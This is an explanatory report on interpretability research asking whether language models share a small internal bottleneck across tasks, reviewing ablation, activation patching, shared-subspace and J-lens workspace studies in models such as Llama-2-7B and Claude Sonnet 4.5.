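# Do language models route many different tasks through a small common bottleneck?

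## What a common bottleneck would be and how one tests for it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. By doing so, it can translate a French sentence into English, work out a sum, finish a half-written program or name the capital of Peru. It does all of this with the same weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed from one request to the next. Engineers do not build in separate parts for translation or arithmetic. Training might have produced separate machinery for each task, or a small common part that every task has to use. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of such networks, have reported several small common parts, but they disagree about what those parts do.

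In this report, a common bottleneck is a small part of a model that many tasks need and through which their task content passes. Task content is information that distinguishes one task or answer from another, such as that the job is translation rather than summary, or that the city is Rome rather than Paris. The definition includes task content because many tasks can need the same small part without passing any content through it. Every program on a computer needs the power supply, for example, but nobody could find out what a program does by studying the power supply.

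### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023 and that much of this research still uses, the list has 4,096 entries. The model then works through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this case. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in:

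stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Unrolling this line shows that the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

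Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word of "The Colosseum is in", a head assigns a weight to each position up to that point, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the last position. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately and, roughly speaking, transforms the information there or supplies stored facts. It uses a matrix multiplication to expand the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second matrix multiplication to return the list to the original length.

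A model's activations are the values it computes for a given prompt, including the residual stream. Editing a weight affects every later prompt, whereas editing an activation affects only the current run.

### Few dimensions and few active items

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the entries. A subspace consists of all combinations of some chosen directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. For example, each point on a flat sheet of paper held at an angle in a room needs three coordinates, but the sheet has only two dimensions. If the activations from many tasks stayed close to a subspace with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, they would be low-dimensional.

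The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If its rank is 8, all its outputs lie in an eight-dimensional subspace, and it can be written exactly as the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total. A matrix is "low-rank" when its rank is far smaller than its size allows.

Sparse activations can still span many dimensions. The points (5, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 7) are each sparse, because each has a single non-zero entry, but together they span all three dimensions. The same can happen in a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a set of activations, the J-space, in which each word of the vocabulary has its own direction and at most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, though the whole set may span the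 entire residual stream. An experimenter can remove a low-dimensional structure by deleting the same few directions on every prompt, but removing a sparse one requires finding which directions are active each time, since they change from prompt to prompt.

### Three places to look

Researchers have looked for small structures shared across tasks in activation directions, in sets of attention heads, and in the degrees of freedom of the weights. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

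A small set of heads can write to many directions in the residual stream. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) selected a small set of heads with strong effects across many tasks. For Llama-2-7B, they chose 20 of the 1,024 heads, or about 2%. But each head in this model can write into up to 128 dimensions of the stream, so 20 heads could together cover 2,560 of its 4,096 dimensions. A few heads may therefore carry many different signals, and each task in that study does have its own vector. Conversely, hundreds of heads and MLP blocks may all add to one shared direction.

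Evidence from weights is even less direct. One well-known line of work counts how few numbers training has to adjust to teach an existing model a new task (the task's "intrinsic dimension"). This count measures how much the model must change to learn the task. It doesn't measure how much of the model is used to perform the task, because a small adjustment can redirect a very large computation.

A "small" bottleneck in the weights could mean a few weights that the model cannot work without, or a few degrees of freedom through which it can learn. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) shows that these are different, at least in two OLMo models. It studied individual weights that ruin the model when set to zero. In OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, zeroing them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a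 model predicts text, by a factor of 3,663. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked ones cut accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from about 61% to 26%, which is close to guessing, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64%. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a low-rank matrix to them, reached about 67% with 0.16% as many trainable numbers as the model has weights. A 7-billion-weight version behaved in much the same way.

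### Use, necessity and sufficiency

For a small structure to be a common bottleneck, many tasks must at least use it. The usual evidence for this is correlational. Activations vary along the directions proposed as the bottleneck in every task, or a simple classifier can identify the task from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often draw causal conclusions from this type of evidence. In their running example, a classifier can predict from some layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. The layer then contains information about the refusal but may not produce it, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the behaviour.

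Testing a causal claim requires an intervention. The bluntest is ablation, which means removing a component during a run and seeing what the model can no longer do. If translation, arithmetic and recall all fail, the component looks necessary for all of them. If they survive, the result is harder to interpret, because some components have backups. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over when the main head is disabled. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A component may therefore be important even if ablating it does only slight damage.

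Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. To find where a model stores the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter runs "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the model becomes more likely to output "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The same operation can test for sufficiency. The experimenter starts with a run that fails on a corrupted prompt, copies in one component's activation from a run that works, and checks whether this restores the right answer.

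Showing that a component is necessary does not show that it is sufficient, or vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which a component C gives the right output if either A or B works. Breaking A alone does not change the output because B still works, so A is not necessary. Repairing A alone in a run where both have failed restores the output, so A is sufficient. If C needs both A and B, A is necessary but not sufficient. Sufficiency is also easy to show late in the model. Copying the whole residual stream at the final layer always restores the original answer, because by then the stream contains the result of everything before it, so a restored answer is informative only when the copied piece is small.

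Both methods support conclusions only about the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that an intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the further claim that "this is *the* refusal mechanism".

### Matched controls

A model can also break because an experimenter damaged it too heavily, regardless of where. The standard way to check for this is a matched control, which applies an intervention of the same dimension and size to other directions or components. A small numerical example shows what "size" means.

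Let the activation be h = (3, 4, 12), and suppose that the proposed bottleneck is the single direction q = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The amount of h that lies along q is the dot product:

q·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 12 = 5

To remove the direction, subtract that amount of q from h:

h − 5q = (3, 4, 12) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 12)

The removal reduced the squared length of h, which papers in this area call its energy, from 9 + 16 + 144 = 169 to 144, a drop of 25, or about 15%. To remove a subspace of several dimensions, one does the same for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. *DECODESHARE* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this projection to real models.

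A control direction r = (0, 0, 1) matches q in dimension, since both are single directions. But r·h = 12, so removing r takes away 144 of the 169 units of squared length, about 85%. If the model fails without r but still works without q, the experimenter has learned very little, because removing r was nearly six times as large an edit in squared length. An energy-matched control subtracts only 5 of the 12 units along r, which leaves (3, 4, 7). Both edits now move h by a distance of exactly 5, so if the model fails after only one of them, the size of the edit cannot be the reason.

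In real models, removing a proposed bottleneck usually removes more of the activations' squared length than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, which makes the bottleneck look more important. Shao and colleagues show that a random subspace with k of the d dimensions holds, on average, a share k/d of the squared length, or about 2.4% for 100 dimensions out of 4,096. But a few directions hold much of the length of real activations, and a search for directions along which many tasks vary will tend to find them. The random subspace then removes far too little for a fair comparison, so a control that matches the squared length removed has to make a larger change along each of its directions or include more directions.

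### Task content or a general precondition

A structure could pass every test so far and still be the power supply. There is a well-documented case. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations are enormously larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B there are at most four in a layer's output, the largest about 2,600 where a typical value is 0.2, and they sit at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting these four to zero in an early layer cut average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four ordinary activations did nothing. (This control matches the number of values and not their energy: the largest massive activation has more than a hundred million times the squared size of a typical one.)

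The four massive activations are a general precondition for every task rather than a bottleneck that carries information about the task. Their values are practically the same whatever the prompt, so they can't identify the task. Sun and colleagues also tried setting all four to their average over many texts, and accuracy stayed at 69%. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that these activations have little to do with meaning. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single entry in the input to one early MLP block switches them on, even when the rest of that input is random noise.

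Models also differ in how much they need massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B on Wikipedia text from 7 to more than 18,000, but raised that of Phi-4 only from 6.08 to 6.23. Replacing the activations with their average was harmless in almost all cases.

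Replacing a component's output with its average is a useful way to check whether the component carries task content, provided the average is taken over many different tasks. An average over prompts for one task keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including the task itself. Todd and colleagues build their function vectors from such single-task averages, and adding the antonym vector makes a model produce opposites without any examples in the prompt.

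A more direct check is to copy the component's activations from an arithmetic run into a translation run. If the model starts to calculate, the component carried the choice of task. If the model translates as well as before, the component did not carry that choice, though it may still be necessary. This method, called patching, can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the prompts have to differ in the right respect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a question about which country each leads will find the components that track which politician is named, but will miss any that register only that the answer should be a country.

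### Four views

Shao and colleagues hold that very different tasks depend on one small subspace when the model chooses its next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a narrower claim, that flexible reasoning goes through a shared workspace while fluent speech and much routine processing can do without it. Todd and colleagues' results support a third view, that tasks share a small set of attention heads but each task has its own vector. A fourth view is that task information is spread over many layers and components, so a small structure that passes a test may be only one of several routes. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility about the single direction that can switch refusal on and off.

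## The view that all tasks depend on one small subspace

Shao and colleagues make the most literal claim for a bottleneck. They argue that a model's choice of each next token causally depends on a small subspace of the residual stream, and that this subspace is the same for arithmetic, science questions and logic puzzles. In the slides for their ICML 2026 talk, they put its size at 2–3% of a layer's width. If they are right, anyone who wants to monitor or edit a model's decisions could look at about a hundred directions instead of four thousand.

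### Prompt processing and generation

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token, and the software stores them in a cache. Later positions use them to find that token and read information from it. In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Only the newest token goes through the layers, and the attention heads read the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

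Shao and colleagues record and edit activations only during decoding, while the model is writing. Most earlier researchers computed their directions from prompt activations but applied them during decoding. Shao and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is one reason such interventions work erratically.

Working only during decoding also limits what the experiments can show. Deleting something from the newest token's residual stream at layer 10 leaves the processed prompt intact in the cache, where every later layer can still read it, so information about the question can bypass the edit.

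### Finding the shared directions

The procedure works on one layer at a time, most often layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each task, the experimenters run 128 prompts and record that layer's residual stream at each step of the answer. They keep the same number of recordings for each task and subtract the task's average from each one. Then they stack all the recordings and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They keep only as many directions as they need to cover 95% of the variance.

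With eight tasks, this takes 2,989 of the 4,096 possible directions, so the activations as a whole are not low-dimensional at all. The small number comes from the next step, which asks how much each task uses each direction:

r(t, i) = variance of task t along direction i ÷ total variance of task t along all the kept directions

A direction counts as shared if r is at least 0.001 in every task. If a task's variance were spread evenly over 2,989 directions, each would have an r of about 0.00033, so the threshold is roughly three times an even share. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 109 directions pass. The same count on shuffled and on randomly rotated data was near zero, so chance does not explain the agreement between tasks.

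The size of the subspace depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.0001, 2,353 directions pass, and at 0.01 only one does. Shao and colleagues defend 0.001 by showing that the count stays similar when they vary the PCA step, going from 144 to 89 directions as the share of variance kept rises from 80% to 99%. This is a fair reason for choosing 0.001, but the data seem to have no natural cutoff at a hundred directions.

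The result also depends on the list of tasks. When Shao and colleagues extended the list to 13, no direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat passed on all of them, and 35 passed on at least eight. They explain that the strict rule rejects a direction that falls just short on a single task, and that three other models kept between 56 and 122 directions on the same 13 tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "all tasks" to "most tasks" for the model used in most of their experiments.

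Subtracting each task's average before PCA removes the averages from which Todd and colleagues build their function vectors. A direction that took one value throughout translation and another throughout arithmetic would have no variance within either task, so PCA would not select it. The selected directions may still carry information about the task, but the procedure does not select them for it.

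### Removing the directions

To test whether the model depends on the shared directions, the experimenters project them out of the residual stream at every step of the answer, but not during the prompt. They mostly score the result by forced choice, which takes the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The model can therefore still get a question right when its generated text has started to ramble.

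In one experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing a shared 32-dimensional subspace at layer 10 cut average accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%. Shao and colleagues then split the subspace in two. Removing three directions that they identify as an interface for reading out tokens did not reduce accuracy (44.9%), but removing the other 29 lowered it to 27.3%. The drop therefore can't be explained only by the model losing its ability to output the letter of its answer.

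A larger comparison used 48 dimensions and seven sets of multiple-choice questions. The controls were 48 directions found by applying the same method to prompt activations, and 48 random directions.

| Questions | Guessing | Unmodified | Shared directions removed | Prompt-estimated directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 53.3 | 23.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
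| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 50 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 69.1 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 51.2 | 27.2 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| QASC (science, two facts) | 12.5 | 48.9 | 13.7 | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 25 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 32.7 | 32.1 |

*Accuracy in percent; the guessing rates follow from the usual number of options.*

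Accuracy drops by 19.5 points on average, and hardly changes under either control. On the sets where the model started above chance, its accuracy falls close to chance. Accuracy on StrategyQA does not fall, but it was already at chance, so this result cannot show whether StrategyQA depends on the subspace. LogiQA started only seven points above chance. The evidence for a broad effect therefore comes mainly from the other five sets.

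The strongest evidence is the energy-matched control, which accounts for the size of the edit. Shao and colleagues had to delete 1,843 directions outside the shared set to remove as much squared length as deleting the shared directions did. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was then 54.0%, slightly above the unmodified model's 51.7%, whereas deleting the shared directions lowered it to 21.7%. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 47.4% to 46.5% in the control and to 27.0% when the shared directions were deleted. The size of the edit seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

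All seven sets are multiple choice, however, so the subspace they share might simply be what a model needs to answer multiple-choice questions. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) raises this concern about its own experiments, where a subspace could preserve the common answer channel instead of the task, and checks it by asking the same questions with the labels 1/2 and A/B. Shao and colleagues ran a similar check. Removing the subspace lowered the score by 11.7 points when the model chose between letters, by 10.9 when it chose between labels such as "Option A", and by 7.8 when the experimenters scored the full text of each answer. The letters therefore account for some of the effect but not most of it.

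The effect also appears on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options, where the model writes out its working. Removing the shared subspace lowers accuracy from between 16% and 20% to almost zero. Removal does damage even when it stops before the model reaches its answer. In a run with longer solutions and a starting accuracy of 25.0%, accuracy fell to 14.1% when the subspace was removed only during the first third of the solution, 6.2% when it was removed only during the middle third, and 12.5% when it was removed only during the last third.

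Two further results weaken the case. The first is evidence against the claim that only activations from the decode phase reveal the right directions. In a second comparison, which used 126 dimensions, directions estimated from the prompt did about as much harm as the decode-time ones on five of the multiple-choice sets. For example, the CommonsenseQA score fell from 55.6% to 20.4% with the prompt-estimated directions and to 23.8% with the decode-time ones. Shao and colleagues present this comparison as a replication of the first. It does replicate the GSM8K result, where the prompt-estimated directions were harmless, but it contradicts the table above on those five sets.

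The second is the leave-one-task-out check, which tests whether accuracy on a task falls only because the task's own data helped define the subspace. The experimenters estimate the subspace without one task and then test it on that task. When the model writes its answers freely, mean accuracy over eight tasks falls from 27.4% to 15.1%, compared with 27.1% when random directions are removed, and GSM8K again drops to nearly zero. That is good evidence that the subspace is shared. In forced choice, though, the average drop is only about six points, from roughly 40% to 34%. CommonsenseQA loses 4.1 points here, compared with 30.2 in the table. The two experiments may differ in the number of directions removed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the drop in a task's forced-choice score seems to come from directions that the task's own data helped select.

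The gap between the two scoring methods is also suggestive, because part of the drop in free-form accuracy probably comes from the model failing to end its answers properly. The unmodified model ends about 91% of its free-form answers properly. Removing the shared subspace lowers this to 45% and makes the answers 50% longer. A model with this problem will do badly on every task, regardless of its knowledge of science or arithmetic. However, forcing a fixed format on the final answer raised accuracy only from 15.1% to 16.4%.

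### Borrowing the component from another question

So far, the experiments show that the model depends on the shared directions for a fairly wide range of tasks. They don't show that the content of the tasks passes through those directions. The patching experiments are more informative about this.

Shao and colleagues collected the questions that the model answered correctly without the removal but incorrectly with it, then reran them with the missing component put back. Llama-2-7B-Chat had 449 such questions at layer 10. Restoring the component at every step corrected all 449 answers, and restoring it only at the first step corrected 385, or 86%. Filling the subspace with a random vector of matched size corrected 8%, restoring a random subspace corrected 5%, and patching the part of the state outside the shared subspace corrected none.

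Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Deleting a component and then restoring it at every step recreates the unmodified run, so the 100% was guaranteed. The 0% was probably guaranteed too, because the deletion didn't change the rest of the state and left nothing there to restore. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the random controls were also much stronger, and at layer 10 a random subspace rescued half of the questions.

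Shao and colleagues found that a component from a different question rescued about as many answers as one from the same question. They tested this on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a component from the same question rescued 75% of the answers, and one from another question rescued 79%. In two smaller runs, with 42 and 43 questions, they took the component from a different multiple-choice task. It rescued 79% and 81%, compared with 74% and 79% for the question's own component. Changing the step the component came from also made little difference. On open-ended maths and coding tasks, a component from the wrong step of the same answer rescued 36% at that layer, compared with 38% for one from the right step.

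Copying in the component from another question restores the model's right answer to the question it was asked. If the subspace carried the content of the question, the copied component should instead push the model towards the other question's answer, just as an activation from a prompt about the Louvre pushes a model towards "Paris". The information that picks out the right answer must have come from the rest of the residual stream or from the cached prompt, both of which the edit left unchanged. The copied component apparently supplies something that all these questions have in common.

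Replacing the component in this subspace with a random vector of the same size from the same subspace rarely works, so the component's content matters. In this respect the subspace resembles the massive activations. Shao and colleagues set the component to zero, a value that may never occur in normal use, so it would be worth repeating Sun and colleagues' test of substituting the average value. If an average over many tasks worked as well as the original, there would be little doubt that the subspace at this layer is a general precondition.

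Shao and colleagues read the result differently. They take it to remove the suspicion that the patch carries the answer to the question, and they conclude that patching restores a shared decision channel. They are right about the first point. But if the component from another question works just as well, the word "channel" seems too strong, because a channel's output should depend on its input.

The question is not settled, for three reasons. First, AQuA is poorly suited to this test. The model's accuracy on it ranges from 18% to 27% across the paper's runs, and guessing would give 20%, so many of the correct answers must have been lucky. Second, the borrowed components came from other multiple-choice questions, so they could all have carried the same content, such as an instruction to pick one of the options. Borrowing a component from a translation or a poem would be a harder test. Third,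 the pattern changes deeper in the network. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the question's own component rescued every answer, while one from another question rescued only 25%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 58% and 36%, although in Falcon-7B-Instruct borrowed components still worked 92% of the time. So in two of the three models, the shared subspace near the end of the network seems to hold something specific to the question.

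### What the shared directions resemble

To see which words the shared directions point towards, Shao and colleagues also measured how strongly each direction lines up with the unembedding's directions for different families of tokens. At layer 28 of Llama-2-7B, the shared directions line up most with the newline (0.37, against 0.20 for other directions), then with digits (0.31 against 0.26) and with words that frame an answer (0.28 against 0.21). The shared and other directions do not differ for sentiment words. Shao and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a "decision scaffold" and does not process every kind of meaning. This fits the idea of a precondition quite well, because line breaks and answer phrases are part of laying out a solution, whatever the problem is.

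Another of their tests suggests the opposite. A simple classifier given only the 29 damaging directions detects digits with an average precision of 0.97 (out of 1) and equation symbols with 0.67. Given only the three readout directions, it scores 0.13 and 0.06. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the 29 directions store structured task information. But the result is correlational, and knowing that a model is processing digits does not tell us which sum it is doing.

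The subspace found also depends on how the model generates text. The main experiments use greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable token. When Shao and colleagues instead sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the procedure still found a small set of shared directions. But these lay at an average angle of 57 to 71 degrees to the greedy ones, where 0 would mean the same subspace and 90 an entirely separate one. They describe their method as aligned with a way of generating text and don't claim that the subspace stays the same across all such ways.

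Most of this evidence comes from two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Falcon-7B-Instruct, and one 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shao and colleagues saw similar drops in models with 3, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The weakness of the main models is also a problem, because a model that starts at 50% on a four-choice test can fall only 25 points before it reaches chance, where many different kinds of damage look alike. A stronger model's score could fall further, which would make it easier to see whether some tasks suffer more than others.

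If a subspace encodes which task the model is doing, one would expect removing it to harm some tasks more than others. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the subspace containing the vectors for a model's main tasks made performance on those tasks worse but left performance on unfamiliar ones largely intact.

### A subspace that does carry answers

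*Beyond the Readout* (2026) found a 13-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that plays the same causal role in four tasks: addition and subtraction, with the numbers given as text or as images. The subspace holds the result of the calculation. But the axes that encode this result are not identical across the four tasks, and copying the component directly from one task to another recovers only 45.5% of the effect on average. The subspace is small and carries content, but the tasks that share it are closely related.

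Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt pairs up to 48 descriptions with the matching words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and the model must give the word for a new description. With 24 examples, the model gets 88% right.

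The experimenters recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. From about layer 38 onwards, the activations for different words kept nearly the same arrangement relative to each other from one layer to the next. To isolate the part of the stream that carries this arrangement, the experimenters used generalized canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns shared by several sets of measurements. They then shuffled the words separately at each layer and kept only the dimensions whose agreement across layers was stronger than in the shuffled data. This left about 1,180 dimensions, or 14% of the stream, which is too many to call a narrow bottleneck.

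To test what information passes through this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time and copied in only the subspace component from a run on the intact prompt. This recovered up to 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word when the new description was wrong, up to 91% when the descriptions in the examples were wrong, and up to 88% when the words in the examples were wrong. Recovery was highest at around layers 40 to 42, and random subspaces of equal dimension recovered far less. Unlike in the AQuA experiment, the copied component carries the answer to the question in its original prompt.

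Even at the most sensitive layers, deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by only a little more than 1, leaving the word with about a third of its original probability. Keeping the subspace and deleting everything else preserved nearly normal performance at most layers. The subspace is therefore nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has other, partly overlapping routes to the answer.

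Removing a subspace that carries information often leaves the same information recoverable from the rest of the model's activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the subspace meant to encode which language a model was working in, but a freshly trained classifier still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

Xu and colleagues report that the structure carries over between contexts, but their contexts are different sets of examples for the same task. They took the difference between the model's representations of two words after one set of examples, and rotated it to fit the subspace that forms after another set. Adding the rotated difference in that second subspace shifted the model strongly from one word towards the other. The rotation has to be learned from data, so even within one task the subspaces from different prompts do not line up without it. The match improves as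 the number of examples grows towards 24.

They repeated the analysis on four more tasks: antonyms, capitals of countries, the countries of landmarks, and the states of American national parks. A subspace with similar properties appeared each time, again in the middle layers. But they fitted a separate subspace for each task, and they don't report how much the subspaces overlap or what happens when a component from one task is put into another. The five tasks might use one common space of word meanings, or five separate spaces that form in the same way at the same depth. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) note the same gap across the field, where researchers tend to assume that different benchmarks draw on a shared internal structure but nobody had checked the representations themselves.

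## The view that only flexible reasoning passes through a shared workspace

Removing Shao and colleagues' subspace damaged nearly every task on which the model had scored above chance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a structure whose removal does much narrower damage. Without it, a model still writes fluently, classifies text and answers multiple-choice questions, but it mostly fails at problems with an unspoken intermediate step.

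The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. According to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently, and information reaches all of them only by entering a small shared workspace. A language model could have such a workspace whether or not it is conscious.

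Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

### Turning an activation into a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It is based on how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer. Suppose an experimenter adds a small amount to one entry of the residual stream at some layer and position. This changes the entries of the final layer's residual stream at that position and later ones. Dividing each of these changes by the amount added gives a rate of change. A stream with 4,096 entries has 4,096 × 4,096 such rates, and the table of these rates is the Jacobian.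 Multiplying a small change by this table predicts its effect on the final layer's residual stream.

A Jacobian from one prompt describes what a direction does in that prompt, which may be unusual. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, over every position t in a passage, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J = average of (change in the final stream at t′ ÷ change in this layer's stream at t)

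This leaves one table per layer, which describes what a direction does in general. The last step applies the unembedding:

token scores = unembedding × normalised (J × activation)

Each token has its own row in the product of the unembedding matrix and J. This row, called the token's J-lens vector, is a direction in the layer's activation space. The token scores higher the larger the activation's component in that direction.

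A residual stream with only two entries shows why J matters. Suppose the unembedding reads "spider" from the first entry, and the remaining layers exchange the two entries on average. The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (0, 1), because a model that will say "spider" must hold it in the second entry at this layer. An older method, the logit lens, would miss it, because it applies the unembedding directly to the activation and so reads the first entry. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens starts to show useful intermediate steps at about layer 38, and the logit lens at about layer 62. Before about layer 38, the lists from both are mostly noise, and after about layer 92 they show only the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between the workspace.

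The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so any activation can be built from enough J-lens vectors. The J-space contains only the activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with positive weights, where k is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the sum of this kind that comes closest to it, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

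The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel thinks this definition guarantees much of the result. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he points out that the J-lens selects directions by how strongly they dispose a model to say something, so unsurprisingly the model can report what they represent. He adds that the logit lens, which measures even more directly what the model is about to say, recovers much of the same structure. He is right about reports. In one experiment, the model silently picks a sport and then names it, and replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction makes it name rugby. Gurnee and colleagues say that some such link follows from how they built the lens. The objection is weaker where the model never says the word.

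Hoel also doubts the boundaries of the workspace, and says that early measurements on open models do not show them as sharply. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc", with no principled way to tell a workspace representation from one that merely prepares the next word. They have some evidence for the lower boundary that does not depend on the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a mixture of the starting vectors for two country names, varying the proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. Hoel describes this as the model committing to an interpretation, which seems fair, but the result does show that processing changes at the depth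 where the word lists become readable.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to a spider and from the spider to 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the J-lens lists in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses it by exchanging it for another animal. Let the J-lens vectors be s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and let the activation be h = (4.6, 0.8, 7). This activation contains four units of spider and one of ant:

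h = 4s + 1a + (0, 0, 7)

The coordinate swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = 1s + 4a + (0, 0, 7) = (3.4, 3.2, 7)

After this edit, at every token position, Sonnet 4.5 answers 6 instead of 8.

After the swap from spider to ant, later layers used the ant concept to produce an ant's number of legs. Hoel's objection does not explain this, because if the spider direction only pushed the model towards saying "spider", the swap would have pushed it towards saying "ant". The result is also the opposite of the one from Shao and colleagues' subspace in the early layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a component taken from another question restored the original answer. Swapping a concept in the J-space changes the answer to fit the new concept, so the J-space does carry task content.

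The swap also works on other kinds of unspoken steps. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens shows "fight" before the model has begun the second line, which ends in "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affects the word before it. When a Chinese prompt asks for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appears in the middle layers, and swapping it for "long" makes the model write the Chinese for "long". In Opus 4.5, when the prompt is "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reaches the top of the J-lens list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and then the answer, 49.

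Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-step factual questions, counting a swap as successful if the new answer became the model's first choice. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps like these could succeed merely because the direction for the intermediate concept already contains part of the answer. For instance, the directions for France and Paris might overlap, or both might include a general Frenchness that the model combines with "capital city" without working out the country. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model finds the country first and then the capital.

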